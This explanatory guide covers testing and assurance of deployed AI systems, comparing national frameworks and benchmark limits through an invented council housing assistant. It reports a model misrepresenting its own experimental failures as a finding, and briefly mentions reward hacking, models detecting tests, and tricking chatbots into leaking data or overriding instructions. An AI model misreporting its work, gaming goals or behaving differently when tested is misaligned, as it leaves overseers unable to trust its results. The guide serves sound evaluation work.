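# How to design context-specific testing and assurance for deployed AI systems

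## What official guidance asks of those who test a deployed AI system

Context-specific testing of an AI system means testing it in the setting where an organisation will use it, with the users, questions, data and consequences found there. Assurance uses test results and other evidence to justify confidence in the system, in a form that outsiders can inspect and challenge. The field takes most of its vocabulary from software and safety engineering, but AI breaks some of the assumptions behind ordinary software testing. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency notes in *Evaluate*, its introduction to testing, that the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and that a change in data or parameters can matter far more than a small change to conventional code. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards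 and Technology (NIST), gives a reason more specific to deployment, which is that a system that works well in one evaluation may perform differently once other people and organisations start to interact with it.

### Systems, models and the words for checking them

An AI system is the whole deployed product: the model, its instructions, data sources, filters and interface, and the people who work with it. The model is the trained component that produces the outputs. NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to assess security but examines only the model, so its findings will not reflect the security of the system because they leave out the infrastructure. The system's deployment context is the users, tasks, data, surroundings, rules and consequences of one particular use.

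In an invented example, a city council runs an assistant that answers residents' questions about housing support from the council's own policy pages. It holds 20,000 conversations a month. It can answer, ask a question back or hand the resident over to staff, but it cannot decide a claim. Thousands of other organisations may rent the same model, but the system is unique to the council because it includes the council's policy pages, its instructions and the housing officers who take over conversations. The context is also unique to the council, and it includes people who may lose their homes if they act on a wrong answer.

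Evaluation is the broadest term in NIST's hierarchy of terms for checking such a system. It means determining, by a defined and documented method, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one of many evaluation methods, and a strict one, because it measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure. Sending the council's assistant 500 fixed questions and counting the answers that agree with the policy pages would be a test. Interviews with residents would not be a test, but they could form part of an evaluation.

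Verification is an evaluation of whether a system meets its specification, and validation is an evaluation of whether it meets the needs of its intended use. If the council's specification forbids the assistant from promising that a claim will succeed, a tester can verify the rule by repeatedly asking for such a promise in different ways. To validate the assistant, the council has to find out whether residents who need housing support get the right information or reach the right member of staff. An assistant could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, it accurately reports policy pages that don't address the question most residents ask. NIST notes that validation requires knowledge of the use, its context and the organisation's own requirements. A supplier can therefore provide a good verification report, but the council or someone who knows its service has to do the validation.

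The Cross-Government Testing Community, a network of UK public-sector test specialists, distinguishes testing from evaluation by what is assessed, whereas NIST distinguishes them by method. In the Community's *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, testing means checking the whole AI-enabled system, with its infrastructure, integrations, interfaces and data flows, and evaluation means assessing the model inside it. The Community also describes testing as generating evidence, evaluation as interpreting it in context and assurance as giving confidence, which is consistent with NIST's distinction. The difference could still cause trouble in a contract, because a supplier who promises "an evaluation" may, in the UK sense, owe only a study of the model. It is safer for the contract to state what the supplier will assess and against which criteria.

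Verification and validation cause less confusion, since the British, American and Australian documents define them in nearly the same way. The machine learning term "validation dataset" can still mislead, however. It means data for comparing candidate models, according to the glossary of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025), so a good score on it does not amount to validation in the sense above.

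NIST's definitions do not include assurance. A workable definition is justified confidence that a system is fit for a stated use, where others can inspect the justification.

### The UK framework

The Community's framework grew out of a workshop in March 2025. A beta version followed in June, according to CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on the blog of the UK's Central Digital and Data Office. Reviewers from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions, NHS England and other bodies worked through it between June and August. It covers rule-based systems, machine-learned predictive models, generative AI and autonomous agents, and it rests on 11 principles:

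1. Design context-appropriate testing: test under conditions that reflect real use, beyond idealised training scenarios.
2. Test the quality and diversity of the data, because gaps and biases there lead to unfair or unreliable results.
3. Test autonomy: watch how a system with any freedom to act behaves over long unattended periods and in edge cases.
4. Test for drift and change: retest whenever the model, the data or the pipeline changes, and keep versions so that the team can reproduce a fault.
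5. Adopt a risk-based approach, with rigour in proportion to the possible impact on people and services.
6. Test what you can explain or interpret: check that an output makes sense as well as whether it is correct.
7. Treat ethics as testable risk: put scenarios such as an unfair denial of service into the test plan.
8. Look for what nobody intended, such as a chatbot that users can trick into revealing confidential information.
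9. Test safe and predictable failure.
10. Benchmark performance holistically: measure efficiency, scalability and resilience under load along with accuracy.
11. Build and observe quality from the start, with tests in the early stages and throughout development.

Some of the principles give testers much more detail than others. The Community is fairly specific about risk. It says a system that could endanger lives or determine someone's legal position needs exhaustive testing, possibly with formal verification or an external audit, and even a low-risk tool needs lighter checks on every relevant quality. The principle on safe failure is a single sentence, though the Community lists readiness measures for the stage just before launch.

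Under the principles, the guidance lists 21 quality attributes in four groups. The group most concerned with harm covers autonomy, fairness, safety, ethical compliance, security, and side effects and reward hacking (a system's gaming of the goal its designers set). Another group concerns oversight and covers transparency, explainability, accountability and compliance. A third concerns how well the system does its job and covers functional suitability, performance efficiency, reliability, maintainability and evolution, which here means the ability to learn from experience without breaking what already worked. The last group is a mix of usability, accessibility, compatibility, portability, adaptability and data correctness. Each attribute comes with a suggested focus for testing. For autonomy, testers push the system outside its normal range and check that it defers to a human when it crosses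 a threshold. In the council's case, the test might involve a resident who mentions, halfway through a question about rent, that bailiffs are at the door.

The guidance sets out nine test modules for assessing the attributes. For the council's assistant, data and input validation would begin with checking that the policy pages are current and complete. Functionality testing checks that the assistant correctly answers the residents' questions it was built to handle. Bias and fairness testing compares how the system treats different groups, which for a UK public body also supports compliance with the Equality Act 2010. Explainability and transparency testing would show whether staff can trace an answer back to its source. Robustness and adversarial testing covers stress, uncertainty and attack, while performance and efficiency testing covers speed, load and use of resources. System and integration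 testing follows the whole process from a resident's question to the final outcome, including any hand-over. User acceptance testing and ethical review are the last checks before launch, and continuous monitoring and improvement begins afterwards.

The Community expects teams to choose and weight the modules according to the risk and the type of technology. For a rule such as "income under £20,000 and savings under £5,000", a tester can be almost certain of the result after writing a case for every combination and for the exact boundary. Testing can't give certainty about a generative system because its outputs are open-ended, so the Community recommends a mix of numerical measures, human judgement and adversarial prompts. The council's assistant needs both kinds of test because fixed rules decide who qualifies for housing support, and the assistant uses a model that may phrase those rules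 differently each time.

The framework is not binding by itself. The Community calls it a living tool and lets departments adapt it. A department can require its own staff to follow it, as the Ministry of Justice did in its *Engineering AI Governance Framework*. The ministry refers its engineers to the Community's text for testing requirements, and clears an AI system for deployment only after it has passed all required tests and the team has fixed any problems found. NHSBSA has gone less far, reporting in *Testing AI* that its testers are considering a test framework based on the Community's.

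### The Australian standard

Australia took a more formal route with its AI technical standard, whose release Pollock reported in late July 2025 in *Govt use of AI now guided by technical standard*. The standard has 42 statements of what an agency needs to do, with 148 numbered criteria under them. They cover eight stages of a system's life: design, data, training, evaluation, integration, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning. A further set applies throughout. Each criterion is either required ("agencies must") or recommended ("agencies should"), and explanatory notes suggest ways to meet it.

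Statements 26 to 30 cover formal testing, the phase in which the team freezes a version of the system and uses the test results to decide whether to deploy it. Fifteen of the 19 criteria are mandatory.

| Statement | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| 26. Adapt test strategies and practices | Mitigate bias in the testing process; define how to decide whether a test case passes | Define how to measure test coverage; define a strategy for adequate testing |
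| 27. Test for specified behaviour | Have people verify the test design; test functional performance, controllability, explainability and transparency, calibration, and logging | |
| 28. Test for safety, robustness and reliability | Test computational performance; test safety measures through negative testing, failure testing and fault injection; test reliability through prolonged stress, edge cases and extreme conditions | Run adversarial ("red team") tests |
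| 29. Test for conformance and compliance | Verify compliance with policy and law; verify conformance with coding standards; test for well-known vulnerabilities | |
| 30. Test for intended and unintended consequences | Run user acceptance and scenario tests with diverse end users in their operating contexts | Run robust regression tests |

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 26* covers much of what separates AI testing from ordinary software testing. One run may not show whether a test case passes, so the notes suggest repeating it and defining thresholds. When nobody can write down the expected answer, a tester can compare the system with whatever did the job before, which for the council might be its telephone desk. The tester can also use metamorphic testing, which means changing the input and checking a rule about how the output should change. For example, if a resident asks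 the same question with worse spelling, the substance of the reply should stay the same.

The five statements mention benchmarks only in a note to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 27*, which suggests considering them for off-the-shelf systems, along with comparison with competing products. An agency that follows this suggestion must still test with real end users under *Statement 30*.

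The split between requirements and recommendations is odd in places. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 28* requires agencies to inject faults and try harmful inputs, but only recommends red teaming, the deliberate attempt to break a system's security and privacy measures. It also only recommends regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken what used to work, although it includes a warning that traditional regression testing is insufficient for AI. A council whose policy pages change several times a year would be unwise to treat red teaming or regression testing as optional. The same agency's *Statement 29* requires agencies to check their code against coding standards, but includes a note that traditional code-analysis tools have limitations for AI models.

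"Must" is also weaker than it looks, because the Digital Transformation Agency says the standard applies to agencies that adopt it, and adoption is optional. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), in effect since 15 December 2025, sets mandatory requirements for most central government bodies, but it only "strongly recommends" the technical standard, the Australian Computer Society reports (ACS, 2025). The explanatory notes are guidance unless they state otherwise. An agency that has adopted the standard must define how it will decide whether a test passes, but it need not repeat runs or use metamorphic tests to do so.

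The requirements also depend on who built the system. The Digital Transformation Agency treats the evaluation statements as fully applicable when an organisation, like the council, connects a ready-made model to its own documents and manages the result. The statements are conditional when an outside provider largely builds and manages the product, so the agency using it may need the provider's agreement or extra testing and monitoring. The agency using the system remains accountable in both cases. A later addendum on agentic AI leaves the existing requirements in place, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*.

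### Where the four countries agree

Singapore's counterpart is the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, which was released in 2022 for traditional AI and later extended to generative AI. Companies use it to assess their systems against 11 governance principles, which differ from the UK's 11. Each principle has desired outcomes and processes for achieving them, and documentary evidence shows whether the company carried out the processes. In the United States, the obligations are in memorandum M-25-21 from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which should be read together with NIST's outline for the concepts.

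| | UK: Cross-Government Testing Community | US: NIST outline and OMB memorandum | Australia: Digital Transformation Agency | Singapore: AI Verify Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-specific tests | A principle in its own right | NIST: validation depends on use and context. OMB: testing must reflect expected real-world outcomes | Must test with end users in their operating contexts | Each company assesses its own system |
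| Documented test assets | Version control, data documentation, formal test report | NIST: record methods, reasons for choices, and limits of results. OMB: must document that the minimum practices are in place | Must provide end-to-end auditability; notes cover test decisions and choice of cases | Documentary evidence for each process |
| Realistic conditions | Pilots with users; final checks in the live environment or an identical copy | NIST: warns that results may not carry over. OMB: real-world testing among its procurement practices | Must use real-world scenarios; should mirror the live environment before launch | Not a separate element |
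| Independent input | External assessors where applicable | NIST: independence of assessors among planned guidance. OMB: independent review before an agency accepts the risk | Must mitigate bias in testing; a note suggests some independence between testers and developers | Not a separate element |
| Safe failure | A principle in its own right | NIST: silent. OMB: must safely discontinue non-compliant uses | Must run failure tests and fault injection | Not a separate element |
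| Force | Voluntary, unless a department adopts it | NIST: outline of a voluntary standard. OMB: binding on federal agencies for high-impact AI | Binding on agencies that adopt it | Self-assessment by companies |

Official guidance agrees most on context and documentation. NIST asks for the most thorough documentation. A test report should state what the evaluators could and could not measure, how uncertain and how general the results are, which surroundings affected the results, and why the evaluators preferred one objective to another. A council that receives a supplier's report could use this list unchanged.

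The documents differ most on safe failure. NIST's outline includes functional safety, such as preventing injuries, among the requirements an organisation might set, but doesn't cover how a system should behave when it goes wrong. The Australian text is the most concrete. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 11* lists mechanisms that testers can try out: warnings to users, automatic recovery to a safe state, transfer of control and manual override. The entries in Singapore's column are sparse because its framework is organised by governance principle, so they aren't evidence of a lack of concern. Singapore also has a Starter Kit for testing applications, which is relevant to choosing tests.

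The American outline is the least settled of the four. NIST's project page, last updated on 30 July 2026, still listed the testing standard as a draft outline, and NIST intends to submit the eventual text to standards bodies as a proposal. Even a finished version would not prescribe particular methods, which NIST has ruled out while the field moves so fast. The British and Australian texts do not set a general pass mark or a minimum number of test cases either, so an organisation that follows all three must still decide for itself what results are good enough.

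### Where testing is a duty

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must test them before they reach the market or enter service. Providers must define the metrics and thresholds for these tests beforehand, and these must suit the system's intended purpose.

That duty does not apply yet. Article 9 belongs to Chapter III of the Act, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the chapter's requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. Its recitals list the late preparation of technical standards for compliance among the reasons for the delay. High-risk systems already in use before the relevant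 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

An assistant like the council's would probably not count as high-risk in an EU city if it only explained policy. If it began to assess who qualifies for support, it would come close to a use listed in Annex III, evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits.

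OMB Memorandum M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. ML Strategies (2025) lists access to housing among the fields covered. Mondaq lists seven minimum practices, and the first is pre-deployment testing. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document that they had put the practices in place, and they must safely discontinue any high-impact use that does not comply.

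OMB also requires an agency that buys a system and cannot inspect its inner workings to test it by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor evaluation data and obtaining the results. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, provided that people can opt out where possible and the agency applies the practices where practicable. The same officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would raise the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary with the justification, as far as law and policy allow.

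Whether a use is high-impact depends on how much weight the AI's output carries in the decision, so human oversight alone does not take a use out of that category. A federal housing assistant that only explained the rules might well fall outside the definition, but an agency that relied on its answers to turn applicants away would struggle to argue that this use was not high-impact.

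## What a benchmark score can and cannot say about a deployment

An organisation that has to decide for itself what results are good enough will often start from a number that somebody else produced. A benchmark is a fixed public set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare many models or systems. Suppose the supplier of the council's model advertises a score of 91% on a well-known benchmark of multiple-choice questions (the figure is invented, like the council). The number may be perfectly accurate. But to get from there to "the assistant will answer our residents correctly", the council has to assume five more things:

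1. The benchmark's tasks resemble the questions that residents ask.
2. The score measures the ability that the council needs.
3. The model did not meet the test questions, or close copies of them, in its training data.
4. The rest of the system, such as the policy pages, instructions and filters, does not change the result.
5. Residents use the assistant in the way that the test supposes.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and the council could not tell from the score that one had.

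### Tasks that differ from the real ones

MMLU, a widely used benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law, medicine and physics, and a model passes an item by picking the right one of four options. Residents give a chatbot no options to pick from; they write that they "got a letter about the rent" and leave out their income. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), states that multiple-choice questions alone would give no meaningful results for a chatbot that people talk to freely.

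A benchmark can also cover the wrong subjects for a deployment. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including chip design, biology and quantitative trading. They deliberately left out government and real estate because they want to track the most advanced models in the fields where those models will matter most. That is a sensible choice for their readers, but it makes the ranking a very poor match for a council looking for a housing assistant.

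Averaging many benchmarks into one index can hide how well a model does the work a buyer needs. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index published by the research group Epoch AI, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A buyer who wanted help with code and looked only at the overall score would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

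### Accuracy on the items and accuracy beyond them

Even when the tasks look right, a benchmark contains only some of the questions its designers could have written. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential items similar to those.

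Let *pᵢ* be the probability that a model answers item *i* correctly on any one run. Benchmark accuracy is the average of *pᵢ* over the benchmark's *n* items, and generalised accuracy is the expected value of *p* for an item drawn at random from the wider population. The same average score can estimate both, but with different uncertainty. The estimate of benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model may answer the same item differently on another run, and enough repeated runs will make that uncertainty negligible. The estimate of generalised accuracy is also uncertain because a different draw of items might have been easier or harder, and only more items can reduce this uncertainty.

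On a hypothetical benchmark of 200 items, a model always answers the same 160 correctly and always fails the other 40. Its accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 80%, with no uncertainty. As an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population of items, that figure has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 74% to 86%.

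Keller and colleagues analysed results from 22 frontier language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The summary that accompanies the publication, NIST's *New Report*, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond in which the intervals are wider for generalised accuracy (accuracy on the wider population of similar items) than for benchmark accuracy (accuracy on the benchmark's own items). Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A council choosing between two such models would have no good statistical reason to prefer the one with the higher score, since a fresh set of similar questions could reverse the order.

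Evaluators commonly calculate the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by √*n*. This gives valid intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. A generalised linear mixed model can estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty together. Keller and colleagues show that it gives narrower intervals for generalised accuracy, though it requires more assumptions about the data. A buyer doesn't need to fit such a model, but can reasonably ask a supplier which of the two accuracies a reported interval describes.

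The same analysis can separate consistent failure on particular questions from occasional failure on any question, which an average mixes together. A set of the tested models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving word problems about small tables and the other judging whether logical arguments are valid. NIST reports that on the table problems, results were more consistent for any one question but varied more between questions than on the logic task. This difference could matter more to a council than the average. If the assistant reliably fails on questions about shared tenancies, staff can find that out and take over those conversations, but they have no such remedy if it fails now and then on every topic.

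Generalised accuracy still applies only to questions similar to those in the benchmark. The interval accounts for chance variation in which questions of that kind were sampled. If residents ask other kinds of questions, the interval will not cover them, even with more benchmark items or better statistics.

### Abilities that the score leaves out

Benchmark designers favour tasks with a clear right answer because they are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) lists this among the reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness. Another is that designers often calibrate benchmarks to show progress over earlier AI rather than to compare AI with people.

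Epoch AI therefore tested models on its own staff's work. In a round published in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. The score was the percentage of the criteria for human employees that the output met, so 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task.

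The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues call a 65% score a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The average therefore does not mean that the models did two-thirds of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A benchmark of separate questions with known answers would be unlikely to catch an error like that, because somebody else has already designed the experiment.

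In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of the October leaders. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index. An index ranks models, but ranking first does not show that a model is good enough for a given job. GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, yet Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering.

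Epoch's result doesn't transfer to the council either. It comes from a small set of tasks at one research organisation with its own standards of quality, and another employer might have accepted some of the work that Epoch rejected. The council would do better to copy Epoch's method, which is to give the system real work and what a new member of staff would have, then grade the output as a manager would.

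### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of public text, which may include public benchmarks. A model trained on a benchmark's questions and answers can score well by recalling them. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they have to look for indirect signs, for example by comparing the model's performance on old and new material.

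Epoch's researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that is nearly a decade old and that the models knew a lot about, and its sequel, released in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the original's hardest difficulty and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so we can't tell from these figures how much prior knowledge helped, but Mantell and Stewart reasonably take them as a sign that the models weren't relying on memory alone. The council could run a similar check by writing questions about a policy page it changed last week.

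A developer can also train a model towards a benchmark without copying any of its items, which Hong and colleagues compare to a school teaching to an exam. This is a case of Goodhart's law: once people make a measure into a target, it stops being a good measure. The score rises because the developer has trained the model for what the benchmark rewards, but the ability that the score was meant to indicate may improve much less.

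Goodhart's law applies equally to the council's own tests. If the team keeps rewriting the assistant's instructions until it passes the same 500 questions, the pass rate will probably improve faster than the answers residents get. The usual remedy is to hold back some questions from everyone who tunes the system. NIST's AITE programme applies the same idea to developers by using blind test data, which they can't train on because they have never seen it. But blind data don't make the test questions more like the ones residents ask, and they don't help with models that can detect when they are being tested.

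### The system around the model

Most published scores measure a model alone, but residents will use a whole system, and every other part of it can change the result. The search component might fetch last year's policy page. A filter might block a resident's message because it mentions violence at home, even though the violence is why they need housing. The other parts can also improve the result, since the policy pages supply local facts that the model might otherwise get wrong.

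IMDA points out that an application can give a correct answer even after retrieving irrelevant documents. In the council's case, the model might have already learned the national rule in training. Its answer would then pass a test this month but become wrong when the council changed its own policy, because the assistant never used the page.

The software around a model can also raise its score. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, in which human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to the professional's standard. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, but the Center had given the newer models stronger scaffolding,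 the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Part of the rise may come from that software, so a buyer who puts the same model into a plainer system should not expect the same result.

### People who use the system

Some of the best evidence against the assumption about users comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three groups each used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) to work through written medical scenarios. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

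Each participant worked on up to two of ten scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group. Participants had to choose the right level of care on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

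| | Models alone, average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher. Even an accurate benchmark score for the model would not have shown this, because it does not compare the model's use with what people do already. For the council, that comparison would be with residents who read the policy pages themselves or phone the housing desk.

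Information was lost both before and after the models answered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the person added symptoms later. People also hardly managed to pick out the models' correct suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers. In an extreme case, two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was advised to lie down in a dark room while the other was advised to seek emergency care.

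To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, the researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA benchmark. The models mostly reached the human pass mark of about 60%. But in several cases a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while the people using it scored below 20%, and the two scores were largely uncorrelated.

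Using a language model to play the patient, in place of real people, did not work much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Simulated scores for naming conditions had no relationship with the real ones. These results are a good reason for a council that can't afford a user trial not to rely on simulated residents alone.

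The trial provides only limited evidence about today's systems. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that are now far behind the best ones, and they describe their results as a lower bound on performance. The participants were imagining their symptoms, and people who are actually ill might use the models more carefully or with more panic. Newer models may well ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly. The researchers leave open whether gains on medical benchmarks will carry over to real users, and finding out requires testing the newer models with people.

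### Where benchmarks are useful

Benchmarks are still useful. They are cheap, anybody can repeat them, and they let a buyer compare products on the same questions. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to using them, AI 800-2, for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including those that deploy them. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that such evaluations can't meet every objective, but recommends them as potentially useful where time, expertise or resources are short, as they are in most councils. The draft covers, in order, defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It helps to write down the objective before looking at any scores, because otherwise the council tends to choose an objective that fits the available benchmarks.

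Benchmark scores are probably most often used for screening. If a model does badly on a benchmark for answering questions from a given text, the council has little reason to build an assistant on it, since that is most of the assistant's job. For screening, a bad score on a necessary skill is more useful than a good one, because a model may have the skill and still be unsuitable. The shortlist should still be generous, because a model that trails slightly on an overall index can lead on the skill the buyer needs, as Claude Fable 5.1 did on software engineering.

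Benchmarks also help compare versions. When the supplier replaces the model, the council can run the same benchmark on the old and the new assistant, with the same instructions and policy pages. Most of the mismatch between the benchmark and real use then affects both versions alike, although the newer model may have been trained on more of the questions. A sharp drop is a reason to investigate before switching. An unchanged score is weaker evidence, because the new version may be worse at something the benchmark does not cover.

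Some risks are similar across many deployments, and IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some of these, such as hateful or illegal content and common attempts to override a system's instructions. It advises relying on a benchmark only if it is well designed and represents the organisation's specific context. Even harmful content varies somewhat by context, and IMDA lists separate benchmarks for Western, Singaporean and South-East Asian contexts. It lists none for bias in decision making or leaks of sensitive data. What counts as fair depends on the decision, and what a system can leak depends on the records it can access.

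The condition about good design is difficult for a buyer to check. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced the results of its reviews of eight benchmarks. It graded one as verified and three as flawed, and did not have enough information to reach a verdict on the other four. Eight benchmarks are too few to judge the whole field by, but the results suggest that reviewers, too, can struggle to find out how a benchmark's designers wrote and checked their questions.

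### Deciding whether a given score is relevant

The council can work through the following questions in an afternoon, with the supplier on the telephone and a housing officer in the room.

1. **What exactly earned the score?** Ask for the version of the model, its instructions and its tools. If the supplier tested a bare model, the score describes one component of the assistant.
2. **Do the items look like real enquiries?** Mix 20 benchmark questions with 20 recent ones from residents. If the housing officer can sort them at a glance, the tasks do not match.
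3. **Would a passing answer do for a resident?** Read several answers that passed, and ask whether the officer would have been content to send them.
4. **Who could have seen the questions?** Find out how long they have been public, and whether the developer used them or anything like them in training.
5. **Who typed the questions and acted on the answers?** If a script did both, the score contains no evidence about people.
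6. **Is the difference between candidates larger than the uncertainty?** Use the interval for generalised accuracy, because residents will not ask the benchmark's own questions.

If the test items or passing answers don't match the service, the council should set the score aside, unless the benchmark covers a general risk or a basic skill the assistant needs. If they do match, but the supplier tested only the underlying model, the questions were published long ago or the test involved no real users, the score can still help the council make a shortlist or compare versions, but it cannot justify a launch. The housing officer would reject the supplier's 91% score after immediately recognising that the questions were multiple-choice.

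## Describing the deployment and choosing what to test

The council has set aside the supplier's 91% figure, so it needs its own tests. The team first describes the deployment, lists the people who could be harmed, ranks the risks, turns the chosen risks into requirements a tester can check, and sets the pass mark. It decides how much effort each test deserves only after these steps. Teams that start with the tests tend to pick the ones they already know how to run.

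IMDA's Starter Kit has three steps: identify the relevant risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and assess the results. Describing the deployment and choosing what to test belong to the first step. The kit is mainly for the phase just before launch, when the application and its safeguards are complete. The council should describe the deployment earlier, because doing so often shows that the design has to change.

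### The deployment and its operating limits

A good description lets someone who has never seen the service write realistic tests for it. The council's might contain these entries, all invented:

| | The council's entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Tenants, people without a home, and relatives or support workers asking on their behalf; many write on a phone, some in a second language |
| Tasks | Explaining who qualifies for housing support, which documents to send, which deadlines apply and how to challenge a decision |
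| Data | 140 policy pages, which the housing team revises several times a year; no access to residents' case records |
| Surroundings | The council's website, day and night; housing officers take over conversations on weekdays from 9 to 5 |
| Consequences | A resident may apply, wait or give up because of an answer, and no officer reads the answer first |

The entry on surroundings shows a gap in the design. Handing over to staff is one of the assistant's only three actions, but no staff are available for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. The council has to decide what should happen during those hours before anyone can test whether it does.

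Decisions like that go into the operating limits, the written conditions under which the council intends the assistant to work and outside which it should refuse, hand over or stop. A first version could read:

1. The assistant answers questions about the council's own housing support and refuses other subjects.
2. It answers only from a policy page in force that day. If no page covers the question, it tells the resident so and offers a hand-over.
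3. It explains the conditions for support but never tells a resident that a claim will succeed or fail.
4. If the answer depends on a fact that the resident has not given, such as household income, it asks. After two questions without a clear reply, it hands over.
5. It hands over at once if a resident mentions bailiffs, an eviction date within seven days, violence at home or having nowhere to sleep. When no officer is on duty, it gives the emergency number before anything else.
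6. It stops answering and shows the telephone number whenever it cannot reach the policy pages.

Each limit describes a situation a tester can set up and a response to look for. "The assistant handles sensitive situations appropriately" would be useless as a limit, since two testers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether it passed. IMDA specifically asks for a clear approach to crises, so the fifth limit lists its triggers. That list will be incomplete, so testers also need cases like a resident writing "he's going to hurt me if I go back", which uses none of the obvious words.

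### Who could come to harm

An AI system can put people at risk even if they don't use it themselves. IMDA gives the example of a diagnostic application that doctors use but whose mistakes affect patients. The council's list of people at risk would include children in a user's household, an elderly father whose daughter asks questions for him, and residents who wait longer on the telephone because the assistant passes too many easy questions to staff.

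For each possible harm, the team should write down every step that leads from the assistant's output to the harm. Suppose the assistant quotes last year's income limit. A resident who earns slightly more than that closes the page and never applies. The household loses months of support, and because there was no application, the council has no record that anything went wrong. Writing out the steps shows where somebody could intervene, perhaps by having the assistant encourage residents near the limit to apply anyway.

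IMDA reports that organisations generally treat a risk as material if a bad output could damage their reputation or break the law. This is a poor main criterion for a public service, because a resident who gives up will probably neither complain nor sue. IMDA's other considerations, including people's safety and life opportunities, suit the council much better.

### Narrowing the risks

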